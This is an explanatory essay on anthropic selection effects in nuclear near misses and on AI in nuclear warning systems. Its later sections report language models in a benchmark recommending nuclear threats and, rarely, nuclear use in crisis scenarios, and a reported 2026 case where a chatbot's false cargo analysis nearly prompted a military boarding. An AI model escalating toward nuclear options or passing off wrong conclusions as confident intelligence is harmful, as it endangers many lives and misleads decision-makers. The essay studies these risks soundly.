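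They add that scientists have to correct for both this bias and ordinary losses of evidence, such as the erosion of old craters. Evidence from places where a disaster would not have harmed the observers reduces the bias. Astronomers, for example, can count exploding stars in other galaxies. They list nuclear war among the possible threats to humanity's existence but warn that statistics from the deep past generally reveal little about human-made hazards. Applying the formula to false alarms therefore goes beyond its inventors' own use of it.

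### What survivors would think of their officers

Call a false alarm dangerous if it would start a nuclear war unless an officer stopped it, and let *r* be the share of dangerous alarms that officers stop. A share *r* then ends with everyone alive, and a share 1 − *r* ends in war. Let *Q* now be the fraction of people left after a war, compared with how many there would otherwise have been. Averaged over everyone who is around afterwards, the success rate that people see is

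*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*Q*).

The bias is strong only if a war would leave almost no survivors. Suppose officers stop half of all dangerous alarms (*r* = 0.5). If a tenth of the population would survive a war (*Q* = 0.1), the average person alive afterwards sees a success rate of 0.91 and may well think the officers excellent. If nine-tenths would survive, that person sees a rate of 0.53, close to the true 0.5. With *Q* at 0.1, even officers who stopped only one dangerous alarm in ten would seem to stop just over half.

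Most estimates of the death toll from nuclear war are well below the whole population. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay by an undergraduate philosophy student, cites a simulation with more than 90 million people dead and injured in the first few hours, which on its own would leave *Q* near 0.99. Famine and the collapse of power grids would kill many more, and the student assumes a 95 per cent fall in population. One commenter on the essay used 5 billion deaths out of 8 billion people, which makes *Q* about 0.375. Officers who stopped half of all dangerous alarms would then seem to stop 73 per cent of them.

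Another commenter replied that only people who can think about selection effects should count. Nuclear weapons would destroy the cities that have universities, so the number of scientists might fall tenfold even if the rest of the population only halved, which would bring *Q* down to 0.1. But a farmer in a ruined country would also know that there had been a nuclear war, and it is hard to see why that observation shouldn't count.

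### Survival as evidence

Suppose, though, that a war really would have killed everyone. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on catastrophic risks, put a true-or-false question to seven people at or around a conference: is our survival evidence that the Cold War was less dangerous? Five got it wrong, he reports in *Anthropics made easy?* The statement is true, by Bayes' rule:

P(safe | survival) = P(safe) × P(survival | safe) / P(survival).

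Humanity was more likely to survive a safe cold war than a dangerous one, so its survival raises the probability that the cold war was safe. If a reader initially thought the chance of extinction was equally likely to have been 1 per cent or 50 per cent, survival should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50 to 66 per cent.

The question is how dangerous the period was, given that we survived. Armstrong thinks people go wrong by instead answering how likely it is that we survived, given that we are discussing the matter. That probability is 1, however dangerous the period was. A commenter illustrated this with a game show in which six contestants face a challenge that half of them pass, and six others face one that a third of them pass. Three people get through from the first group and two from the second, so a contestant who gets through should put the chance of having faced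 the easier challenge at 60 per cent, even though nobody asks the ones who were knocked out.

The philosopher John Leslie made the point with a firing squad. Many expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though the prisoner would not be alive to wonder about it if they hadn't missed. Elliott Sober once replied that a bystander may draw this conclusion but the prisoner may not, because the prisoner could not have observed any other outcome. On Sober's view, two people who agreed on every fact about the shooting would have to draw different conclusions from it.

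Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, builds a fuller argument on this oddity in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). In the paper's example, Jack lives on Earth, where any supervolcanic eruption might end all life. Jill lives on Mars, which faces no such risk, and has studied Earth's history. Only Jill could have found Earth dead. They know all the same things, except that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. Those facts are no more likely if eruptions are rare than if they are common. Jill can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, so Jack can too.

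Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but denies that anyone should correct the historical record by it. Say that eruptions happened in *k* out of *n* periods and that life survived them all. The probability of one particular history of this kind is

*P*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *P*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> *Q*<sup>*k*</sup>.

The last factor is the same whatever *P* is, so the value of *P* that fits the record best is *k*/*n*, the observed frequency. To get a higher estimate, one has to divide the formula by the chance that anyone survived all *n* periods, which is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Doing so means taking survival as given and ignoring the evidence it provides about *P*. If *Q* is 0.1 and eruptions happened in one period out of 11, the divided formula fits best at *P* = 0.5. But surviving so many periods is evidence that *P* is low, and including that evidence brings the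 best estimate back to 1 in 11.

Survival does not always provide this information. In another of Thomas's examples, a man seeks out ten people who are a hundred years old and eat a Mediterranean diet. He learns almost nothing about the diet from their age, because he chose them for being that old. If he had picked ten people on the diet at random when they were young, and all of them had reached a hundred, he would have learned a lot. Someone who was alive in October 1962 and is still alive today is like the people in the second group, because nobody chose them for surviving.

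### Self-sampling and self-indication

Not everyone accepts this reasoning, because philosophers disagree about what a person can infer from being an observer. Nick Bostrom, one of the three who named the anthropic shadow, formulated two widely used rules. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. (A stronger version samples moments of observers' lives instead of whole observers.) Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should treat their own existence as evidence for theories on which there are many observers.

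A simple example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose two theories seemed equally likely before we took into account that we are alive. On the safe theory, the Cold War had no chance of killing everyone, and on the dangerous theory it had a 90 per cent chance.

Under self-indication, the odds favour the safe theory by 10 to 1, because the dangerous theory predicts on average a tenth as many people today. Jill, on Mars, would also favour the safe theory by 10 to 1.

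With self-sampling, the answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people alive today, everyone in it finds no war in their past on either theory, so survival is no evidence and the shadow is complete. Suppose the class also includes everyone who lived earlier, and that they outnumber the living by ten to one. Today's people then make up 1 in 11 of the class on the safe theory and, counting across many possible worlds, 1 in 101 on the dangerous theory. Finding ourselves alive today therefore favours the safe theory by about 9 to 1.

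Turchin and two anonymous co-authors, who write mostly about runaway global warming, defend the shadow against both results. They argue that earlier people don't belong in the class, because observers able to consider such questions appeared only about 50 years ago. They also argue that self-indication can't cancel a danger that every habitable planet shares, because there are no safer planets for observers to live on. They infer that our world may be so fragile that a small disturbance would cause a catastrophe, and they list nuclear war among the dangers that people may have underestimated for this reason.

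The argument about shared dangers may have some force for hazards that have threatened planets for billions of years, but it is difficult to extend to weapons that people built within living memory and can inspect. A reference class that begins 50 years ago also leaves out people at the time of the Cuban missile crisis, even though they were observers too.

Self-sampling also has a notorious consequence, the doomsday argument. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) gives an example in which humanity has an even chance of ending early, after 100 billion people have lived, or late, after 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth person. Under self-sampling, you were a million times more likely to have that position if humanity ends early, so learning it multiplies the odds of an early end by a million.

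Self-indication cancels this shift, but Thomas finds the motivation for it weak. You could never have discovered that you didn't exist, so it is unclear why your existence should count as evidence of anything. He prefers to start from the Principal Principle, the philosopher David Lewis's rule that one's confidence in an event should normally match its known chance. In Thomas's version, the rule applies directly to people who already know who and when they are, so the 70 billionth person should still give an early end even odds. A drawback is that someone with no idea who or when they were would have to be almost certain of a late end, but he thinks that condition is too exotic to worry about.

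Under this approach, someone who knows that the year is 2026 can treat the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War like the risk of any other event, so survival counts fully as evidence. Survival is worthless as evidence only if one uses self-sampling with a narrow reference class and the war would have killed everyone.

### Near misses that add up to too much luck

Some people think the near misses could be evidence of a selection effect. In *Humanity on the precipice* (2021), an episode of the podcast Rationally Speaking, the host Julia Galef told the philosopher Toby Ord that she would have given many nuclear near misses about a 25 per cent chance each of ending in war. Together, those estimates make the absence of war surprising, which led her to doubt her ability to make them. Ord agreed that such large totals suggest the estimates may be wrong. He added that very little had been written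 about how to assign probabilities to past events whose outcomes we know.

If each of the 13 cases in the Chatham House study by Lewis and colleagues had an independent 25 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of getting through them all without one was 0.75<sup>13</sup>, or 2.4 per cent. Perhaps 25 per cent is too high, perhaps we were lucky, or perhaps a war would have left so few people alive that nearly everyone able to look back would see a past without one.

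The last possibility can be checked with the same formula as before. Treat a war as something that cuts the population once, since an all-out war would probably destroy the warning chains too. If *S* is the chance of getting through every near miss, the chance that a randomly chosen person finds no war in the past is

*S* / (*S* + (1 − *S*)*Q*).

| Fraction of people left after a war (*Q*) | Success rate people see if officers stop half of dangerous alarms | Chance that a person finds no war after 13 near misses at 25% each |
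|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 20% |
| 0.375 | 73% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 2.6% |
| 1 (no selection) | 50% | 2.4% |

If nobody survives a nuclear war, selection makes a peaceful past unsurprising to the people who observe it. If one person in twenty survives, selection removes most of the surprise. If three-eighths of the population survive, a peaceful past is still very unlikely. As a rule of thumb, selection can make a lucky record unsurprising only when *Q* is about as small as the chance of that luck.

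It is much easier to suppose that the estimates are too high. If each near miss had only a 1 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through all 13 was 88 per cent. Even someone who accepts the selection argument in full, with *Q* at 0.375, should agree that the record favours 1 per cent over 25 per cent by about 16 to 1. There are also independent reasons to lower some of the estimates. Galef's examples included Arkhipov, but people added his lone veto when they retold the story. The cases may also have been safe for a shared reason, such as a Soviet rule of waiting for detonations, in which case the estimates should come down together.

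### The nuclear fine-tuning argument

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* reaches the opposite conclusion by drawing on a debate about God. Some physical constants seem to have exactly the values that life needs, and some philosophers take this as evidence of a designer. A standard reply is that if many universes exist with different constants, living things will find themselves in one that suits them. The paper argues that if many universes block the inference to a designer, they also block the inference from a past without nuclear war to good nuclear safeguards.

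The essay starts from four incidents: the submarine B-59, the Norwegian rocket, the bomber crash at Goldsboro, and an accident at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. At Damascus, a dropped wrench hit a Titan II missile, and the fuel later exploded and threw a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. If each incident had a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of getting through all four would be 6 per cent. The student then allows for other incidents and for deliberate war by assuming that 95 per cent of worlds suffered a nuclear catastrophe before 2020, and that each of these lost 95 per cent of its people. A peaceful world would have 8 billion people and a ruined one 0.4 billion. Averaged across all worlds, there would be 0.4 billion people per world with a peaceful past and 0.38 billion without one, so 51 per cent of all people would find no nuclear catastrophe in their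 history.

The sum is right, but it depends on extreme assumptions. If three-eighths of the population survived each war, only about 12 per cent of people would look back on a past without nuclear war. Two of the four coin flips also rely on disputed accounts, in which Arkhipov alone opposed firing and Yeltsin had to decide whether to retaliate.

One commenter raised a more damaging problem. If accidents like Goldsboro often set off a bomb, many worlds should contain an accidental explosion that did not lead to war. American officials could have worked out that one of their own bombers had crashed there, and a couple of explosions in the countryside would not have looked much like a Soviet attack. Nearly everyone in those worlds would still be alive, so selection can't explain why we don't live in one. The student replied that an accidental explosion on American soil would probably have set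 off a war at the time, but was unsure whether the government could have recognised its own bomb. The student added that a single accidental detonation would significantly change the assessment.

Another commenter argued that a long period without catastrophe is strong evidence of low risk under almost any method of anthropic reasoning. The student answered that if there are enough worlds, some world is certain to survive. But that is true whether nuclear weapons are fairly safe or extremely dangerous, so it gives no reason to prefer the theory that they are extremely dangerous. The student was about 60 per cent sure that most worlds with nuclear deterrence had suffered a catastrophe by now.

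*Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold*, an essay on LessWrong, argues more broadly that pointing out who is asking about an outcome is not a satisfying explanation of it. King George VI had five siblings. If he had had six, nobody who knows that he had five would exist in quite their present form, but that doesn't satisfy anyone who wants to know why he had five. Someone drenched by a sprinkler wants to know who turned it on, and hearing that dry people don't ask doesn't help. Similarly, people who ask why the Cold War stayed cold want to know which causes they overlooked, or that it was just coincidence.

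A commenter defended the selection argument by pointing out that the number of people able to ask about a nuclear war depends heavily on whether it happened, whereas the number able to ask about royal siblings doesn't depend on how many there were. That is a fair reason to weigh the evidence differently in the two cases, but it doesn't explain what prevented a nuclear war. Selection didn't prevent any launches, and could at most affect how much we can learn from a peaceful record about officers, locks and launch rules.

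### Which safeguard deserves the credit

The fourth premise has a weakness even if survival counts in full as evidence of low risk, because an uneventful record gives an upper bound on the yearly risk but can't show which safeguard kept the risk down.

In one imaginary country, officers accept 1 per cent of false alarms as real, and leaders launch on half of those they accept. In another, officers accept half of all false alarms, but leaders launch on only 1 per cent of those. Both countries have a 0.5 per cent chance of a launch per false alarm, and so a 61 per cent chance of getting through 100 false alarms without one. A clean record is therefore no evidence about which of the two countries one lives in.

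About one alarm would reach the leaders of the first country, and about fifty would reach the leaders of the second. Nearly all of those fifty would end without a launch and leave everyone alive, so the anthropic shadow could not hide them. No possible threat in NORAD's figures reached the president, which looks more like the first country, although many of the cases were easy.

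## From a duty officer in 1983 to AI in warning systems

The fifth premise is that an AI in Petrov's place would have confirmed the alarm. People usually cite the computer's mistake that night as support. But as Podvig describes it, a computer algorithm raised the alarm and Petrov assessed it. The algorithm followed instructions that engineers had written. Its mistake added one to *n*, the number of false alarms, but is no evidence about *a*, the chance that an AI assessor accepts a false alarm as real.

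People who retell the story also compare the program's best-known failure with an officer's best-known success. Nobody writes about the nights when the same program correctly raised no alarm over sunlight on clouds. The comparison therefore selects on the outcome twice, both times in the officer's favour.

The program's failure is still a useful warning about newer systems. Its designers apparently hadn't allowed for bright reflections at that angle, and the console rated the mistaken result as highly reliable. A system that learns from examples can make the same kind of mistake in conditions missing from its training data. So *a* could be high for some systems in some conditions, but Putin's claim about "any algorithm" goes much further. Even a very simple program that confirmed an attack only when satellites and ground radars both reported one could have been safer than Petrov's colleagues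 as he described them, because it would not have confirmed this alarm. But it would have confirmed a real attack about 15 minutes later than the satellites could.

### Petrov's reasons as instructions for a machine

The small number of missiles is the easiest of Petrov's reasons to automate. A programmer could have written a rule to treat any attack of fewer than fifty missiles, or any attack from a single base, as doubtful. According to Podvig, the Soviet system already sorted alarms by size, into levels such as "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch". But it treated several missiles as a more serious warning than one, whereas Petrov thought that five were far too few to start a war. His rule would need a theory of how the Americans would attack, and an enemy who learned the threshold could stay below it by aiming a few missiles at the leadership. The rule would also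 have been useless against the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, in which American displays showed hundreds or thousands of missiles.

A program could also have checked whether the satellite's picture confirmed the computer's result, though it would have had to recognise when the view was too poor to show a missile. It could have checked the sun's position as well. If Forden and colleagues are right about the reflections, engineers could have calculated in advance when the sun would line up with the missile fields, and programmed it to flag any launch detected then as doubtful. Such a rule is easy to write once somebody has worked out the cause, but the next false alarm may have a cause that nobody has thought of.

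Petrov's doubts about an unproven system can partly be expressed as a number, the share of its past alarms that were false. An assessor program could start from that share and adjust it as evidence came in. But Petrov had also spent weeks debugging the main computer, and he found it suspicious that the supposed missile had passed all 28 or 29 checks. The program that ran those checks had no way to treat a perfect score as a bad sign. A separate program with access to the maintenance records could do so, provided engineers had recorded the faults honestly.

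Judging whether there is any reason for a surprise attack requires the widest context. A language model can read thousands of newspapers and whatever secret reports its owner supplies, which no warning computer could do in 1983. It might be much better at this part of Petrov's job than the old software was. But more context would not necessarily have helped in September 1983. The KGB had told its stations to look for signs of an American first strike, and a system that read their telegrams would have found many alarming reports. Petrov did not have those reports in front of him, which may have made it easier for him to think that an attack was unlikely.

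A modern system could use all of these reasons, so an AI could have rejected the alarm. Whether a particular AI would have done so depends partly on a cut-off that people choose. Petrov reported a false alarm, though he later put the chance of a real attack at about even. A program with the same estimate would have confirmed the alarm if its owners had set the cut-off at 40 per cent, and rejected it if they had set it at 90. The higher cut-off lowers *a* but raises *m*, the chance of dismissing a real attack. A government that can ride out an attack can accept a high cut-off, while one that expects to lose its leaders and missiles within minutes may insist on a low one.

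### When better equipment earns more trust

Soviet officers were hard to fool partly because they knew their equipment was poor. Podvig argues that their job included judging whether the information on their screens could be trusted, and he thinks the system's commanders were unlikely to take irreversible steps in response to its warnings because it was unreliable. Better equipment would produce fewer false alarms, but officers would be more inclined to believe each one.

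Some made-up numbers show how this could go wrong. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and the warning system is sure to detect it. An old system that raises ten false alarms a year produces 10,000 of them for every real warning. A new system that raises one every ten years still produces 100 for every real warning, so an officer who sees an alarm on it should be about 99 per cent sure that it is false. Yet an officer who serves on the new system for five years has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing a false alarm. If one then comes, that officer will have no experience of the system being wrong.

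A better system is more dangerous overall only if officers' trust in it grows faster than its false alarms decline. Suppose the old system gives ten false alarms a year and officers accept 1 in 100, or one every ten years. If the new system gives one false alarm every ten years, officers who accept every alarm will accept false ones no more often than before. But if it gives one a year and officers accept one in five, they will accept a false alarm every five years, twice as often as before.

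Officers also need something to check an alarm against. In June 1980 they could compare NORAD's faulty numbers with data that came directly from the sensors. In a Russian Nuclear Forces Project post, Podvig asks readers to imagine that those officers had instead been looking at an assessment from a sophisticated AI. They could still have telephoned the higher command centre, but the call might not have helped if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its conclusion. The June 1980 numbers were also recognisable as false because they followed no sensible pattern, whereas a false assessment from an AI might be coherent and come with reasons.

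One remedy is to keep the direct sensor feeds and train officers to read them. This works well if the AI merely summarises the feeds, but less well if it combines many weak signals to find an attack that no single sensor clearly shows. In that case, if the officer looks at each feed and sees nothing unusual, the AI may be wrong, or it may have correctly detected such an attack.

Podvig is not sure that AI makes a fundamental difference here. Computers already process almost everything people know about a possible attack, and he suspects that AI may only add to an old problem. He thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more. If planners believe an attack could come at any minute, that belief will shape the officers' checklists and judgment. It would presumably also shape the examples that planners used to train an AI.

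### How readily people defer

Experiments on automation bias show that people do not always use the checks available to them. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study in which people did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be completely accurate, contradicted it. The second mistake is more worrying in a warning centre, because it resembles an officer believing an AI's report of an attack while the radars show nothing.

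People don't always defer, however. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a security-themed identification task. Deference depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. That bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Training could therefore help, though a short course might teach officers just enough to make them rely on AI too much. Neither experiment put anyone in a real warning centre, where a mistake could be catastrophic and colleagues are listening on the line.

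Military accidents provide more realistic evidence, but their causes are harder to separate. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Link 16, a network that lets ships and aircraft share what they are tracking, had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the ship believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and two returning jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The account cites an "expectation and false belief" that the network and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft were working properly. The crew's trust in the equipment was clearly part of the problem. But the crew were also expecting enemy drones and missiles, and commanders had changed the jets' tasks during the mission, so the accident doesn't show how much of the error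 was due to automation bias.

Deference removes the benefit of a second opinion. Suppose an AI and an officer each accept one false alarm in ten, and an alarm goes further only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, one false alarm in 100 gets through. If the officer agrees with whatever the AI accepts, one in ten gets through, the same as with no officer. An officer who defers half the time and judges independently the other half lets through about one in 18. Requiring both to accept an alarm also means that more real attacks are dismissed. If the AI and the officer each independently dismiss one real attack in ten, the alarm will go no further in 19 per cent of real attacks.

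### Tests of language models

The largest recent test of language models on nuclear questions comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate in a crisis or conflict. The other 75 dealt with arms control, whether to acquire nuclear weapons, and how to respond to another state's nuclear programme.

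For each escalation scenario, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied which of nine countries the model was advising. In some versions they added that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. They gave every model each prompt five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected 380,560 responses.

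The models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of escalation responses, but they chose nuclear threats much more often. The share of responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Google's Gemini recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent of its responses, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent. Anthropic's Claude never recommended nuclear use.

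The share of nuclear threats and strikes depended heavily on the acting country, averaging 31 per cent across the models when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. The sentences about survival and a long-range strike raised the share significantly for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT and GLM.

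The models also often gave different answers to the same question:

| Model | Escalation prompts with the same answer all five times | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
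| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| **All models** | 43% | 24% |

This inconsistency would matter in a headquarters where several people use the same model. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, and five staff officers each ask it separately, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will get that recommendation. An officer who gets it may not know that others didn't. Consistency alone is not reassuring, because Gemini was both the most consistent model and the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

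These results are weak evidence about whether an AI would have matched Petrov. In the scenarios, the model chooses how to respond to a crisis but does not have to work out whether a warning is true. In the formula for expected launches, *n* × *h* × *L*, the benchmark is therefore closer to testing *L*, the chance that an accepted alarm leads to a launch, than to testing an assessor. The options also leave out asking for more information, which was Brzezinski's most useful response in his account of the night-time call. When Jensen and colleagues reran some escalation prompts with "none of the above" as an extra choice, the models took it in 12 of 64 responses. Across all four subjects, models that took it mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

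The benchmark also has no human results for comparison, so nobody can say whether a group of generals would do better than 8 or 23 per cent, or whether they would give the same answer five times. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the model versions they tested, which didn't have the documents, tools and special instructions that a military system would have. Developers have since released stronger models.

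Earlier studies that Jensen and colleagues review have similar gaps. As Jensen and colleagues describe them, these studies examine what models do in a conflict, and none tests whether a model can recognise a false warning. Rivera and co-authors ran war games among invented countries, and most models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and co-authors compared models with national security experts in a US–China war game without nuclear options, and found the models could be more aggressive. Payne had models lead opposing states through a nuclear crisis over many turns. The models sometimes reduced the violence under pressure, but never made concessions or withdrew. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

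A direct test would mix false alarms with simulated real attacks, so that a model could not succeed by always answering "false alarm". It would give the same cases to experienced officers and to officers working with the model. The designers would have to disguise the 1983 case, because language models' training data includes accounts of Petrov. A model given five missiles, a new satellite system and a tense September may simply reproduce Petrov's answer from those accounts.

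Such a test would be much easier to run on a model than on people. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 false alarms, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 false alarms and see it reject every one. A computer could work through these quickly, while an officer who judged 3,000 nuclear alarms in a row would soon stop taking them seriously. But the result would hold only for alarms like the ones in the test, and a false alarm in actual use may come from a fault nobody thought to simulate.

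### The Chinese ship

A false intelligence report from 2026 gives some idea of how people handle an AI's mistake outside the laboratory. The report, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, circulated in the US military that spring, during the American war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

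According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which summarises CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo was for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

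The military planned to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN passage in which two sources say armed personnel were preparing to board, and two say military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

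The evidence is weak in the same ways as the evidence for many older near misses. CNN relied on four unnamed sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and the other news reports repeat CNN's. The reports already differ on who found the mistake, with CNN crediting officials and The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* crediting an analyst at the special operations command. The Jerusalem Post also notes that CNN could not learn what the ship was actually carrying. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and an American strike on Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system reportedly used outdated geographical data. Their letter also relies on public reports, so it does not confirm CNN's account.

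If the account is right, people were in the loop at every stage, and most of them let the mistake through. The analyst passed on the chatbot's conclusion, and other people planned an operation around it. The report's ordinary format probably helped the mistake get through, since it gave readers no obvious reason to ask where the finding had come from. The people who finally stopped the operation did so by asking that question, but they had far more time than a missile warning would allow. If a similar mistake in a warning centre took as long to find, it would be discovered only after the missiles had landed or failed to arrive.

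The case doesn't show that AI makes such mistakes more often than people do. American officials made a similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when they insisted that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea under American surveillance before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. The dispute soured relations with China but didn't lead to fighting. That is also a reason to be careful with the claim that the 2026 operation "almost started a war". A boarding might have led to a protest, a standoff or shots, and nobody has published evidence about which was likely.

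The total number of cases is missing here too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy aims to give AI tools to three million military and civilian personnel, and no one outside the government has a count of the AI-assisted reports that have circulated or the errors that people caught early. According to The Jerusalem Post, US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, which would make them harder to count.

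### Human control without the near misses

Governments can justify keeping people in control of nuclear weapons without the Petrov story, because several arguments for it would be just as good if the 1983 false alarm had never happened. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have already made some kind of public commitment to human control.

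Nobody can undo a nuclear launch, so it makes sense to demand an extra check even if the existing system is very reliable. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted the chance of an unauthorised launch to be comparable to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. If one takes that chance to be one in a million a year, engineers would need about three million years of realistic simulation without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system met the standard.

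But this argument supports any extra check, human or not. A second machine with a different design might catch more of the first one's errors than a tired officer would. The argument also assumes that waiting carries little risk. A government that expects to lose its missiles and leaders in the first minutes may think that missing a real attack is just as irreversible. Forces more likely to survive a first strike would weaken that objection, whether a person or a machine does the checking.

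People also argue that someone must be accountable for a decision that could kill millions. Officers and leaders know that they may have to answer for what they do, which can make them careful, whereas a program can't be court-martialled. A sceptic will reply that there may be no courts left after a nuclear war. Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. Petrov thought the investigators had wanted to make him a scapegoat, and an officer who has to approve an AI's assessment but cannot check it could easily become one. Accountability means little unless the officer has enough time and information to say no, and the people who chose and tested the system also have to answer for it.

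Another argument is that copies of one AI tend to fail together. In the earlier example, three command posts each accepted one false alarm in 30 and their errors were independent, so all three accepted the same false alarm one time in 27,000. If the posts instead use copies of one model that receive the same data and always give the same answer, all three accept one false alarm in 30, which is 900 times as many. An enemy who finds an input that fools one copy can also use it to fool the others.

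Identical copies are less of a problem when the posts act separately. If thirty missile units each have a 1 in 30 chance of obeying a mistaken order, and their errors are independent, at least one will probably obey. If identical copies ran all thirty units, there would be only a 1 in 30 chance that any unit obeyed, but in that case they all would.

Officers can fail together too, because they share training, procedures and faulty data. Commanders could also use models from several developers. In the benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in their answers to the escalation questions. But two models can recommend escalation at different rates and still misclassify the same false alarm as an attack, so commanders would have to test for shared errors directly.

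The lack of real attacks is a further reason for caution. An AI can learn from thousands of recorded test launches, but no recording exists of a nuclear missile attack on a country with a warning system. It would have to learn from simulations, which contain planners' guesses about what an enemy would do. Human officers have the same problem, since they also train on simulations. They may be better at noticing that an event resembles nothing in their training, but that assumption needs testing. If neither people nor machines can show that they would recognise a real attack, the safest response is a launch posture that does not depend on recognising one quickly.

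Keeping people in control also means accepting their blind spots. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin described several in a 2020 essay, *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*. One is psychic numbing, in which people's concern fails to grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. Another is that when national security conflicts with saving lives, people may put security first, even if they say they value both. These weaknesses are more worrying in a leader deciding whether to launch than in an officer like Petrov, who had to judge whether an attack was happening. An AI could help a leader by setting out the likely deaths or the case for waiting, but the benchmark does not show that a model would recommend restraint.

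There is also a strategic objection to human control. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because an opponent can expect the leader to back down. A leader who hands the launch to an automatic system can't back down as easily, so the threat may be more convincing. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and the British public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia. They found that automated nuclear threats could be more credible and make people more willing to back down. They also consider such threats extremely dangerous.

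The Soviet proposal for an automatic Dead Hand, which never won enough support, included something similar. According to Podvig, one idea was to activate the system when tensions were high and tell the adversary it was on, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. An automated threat works only if people cannot easily stop the launch, so it would remain dangerous even if the AI behind it were better than Petrov at recognising false alarms.
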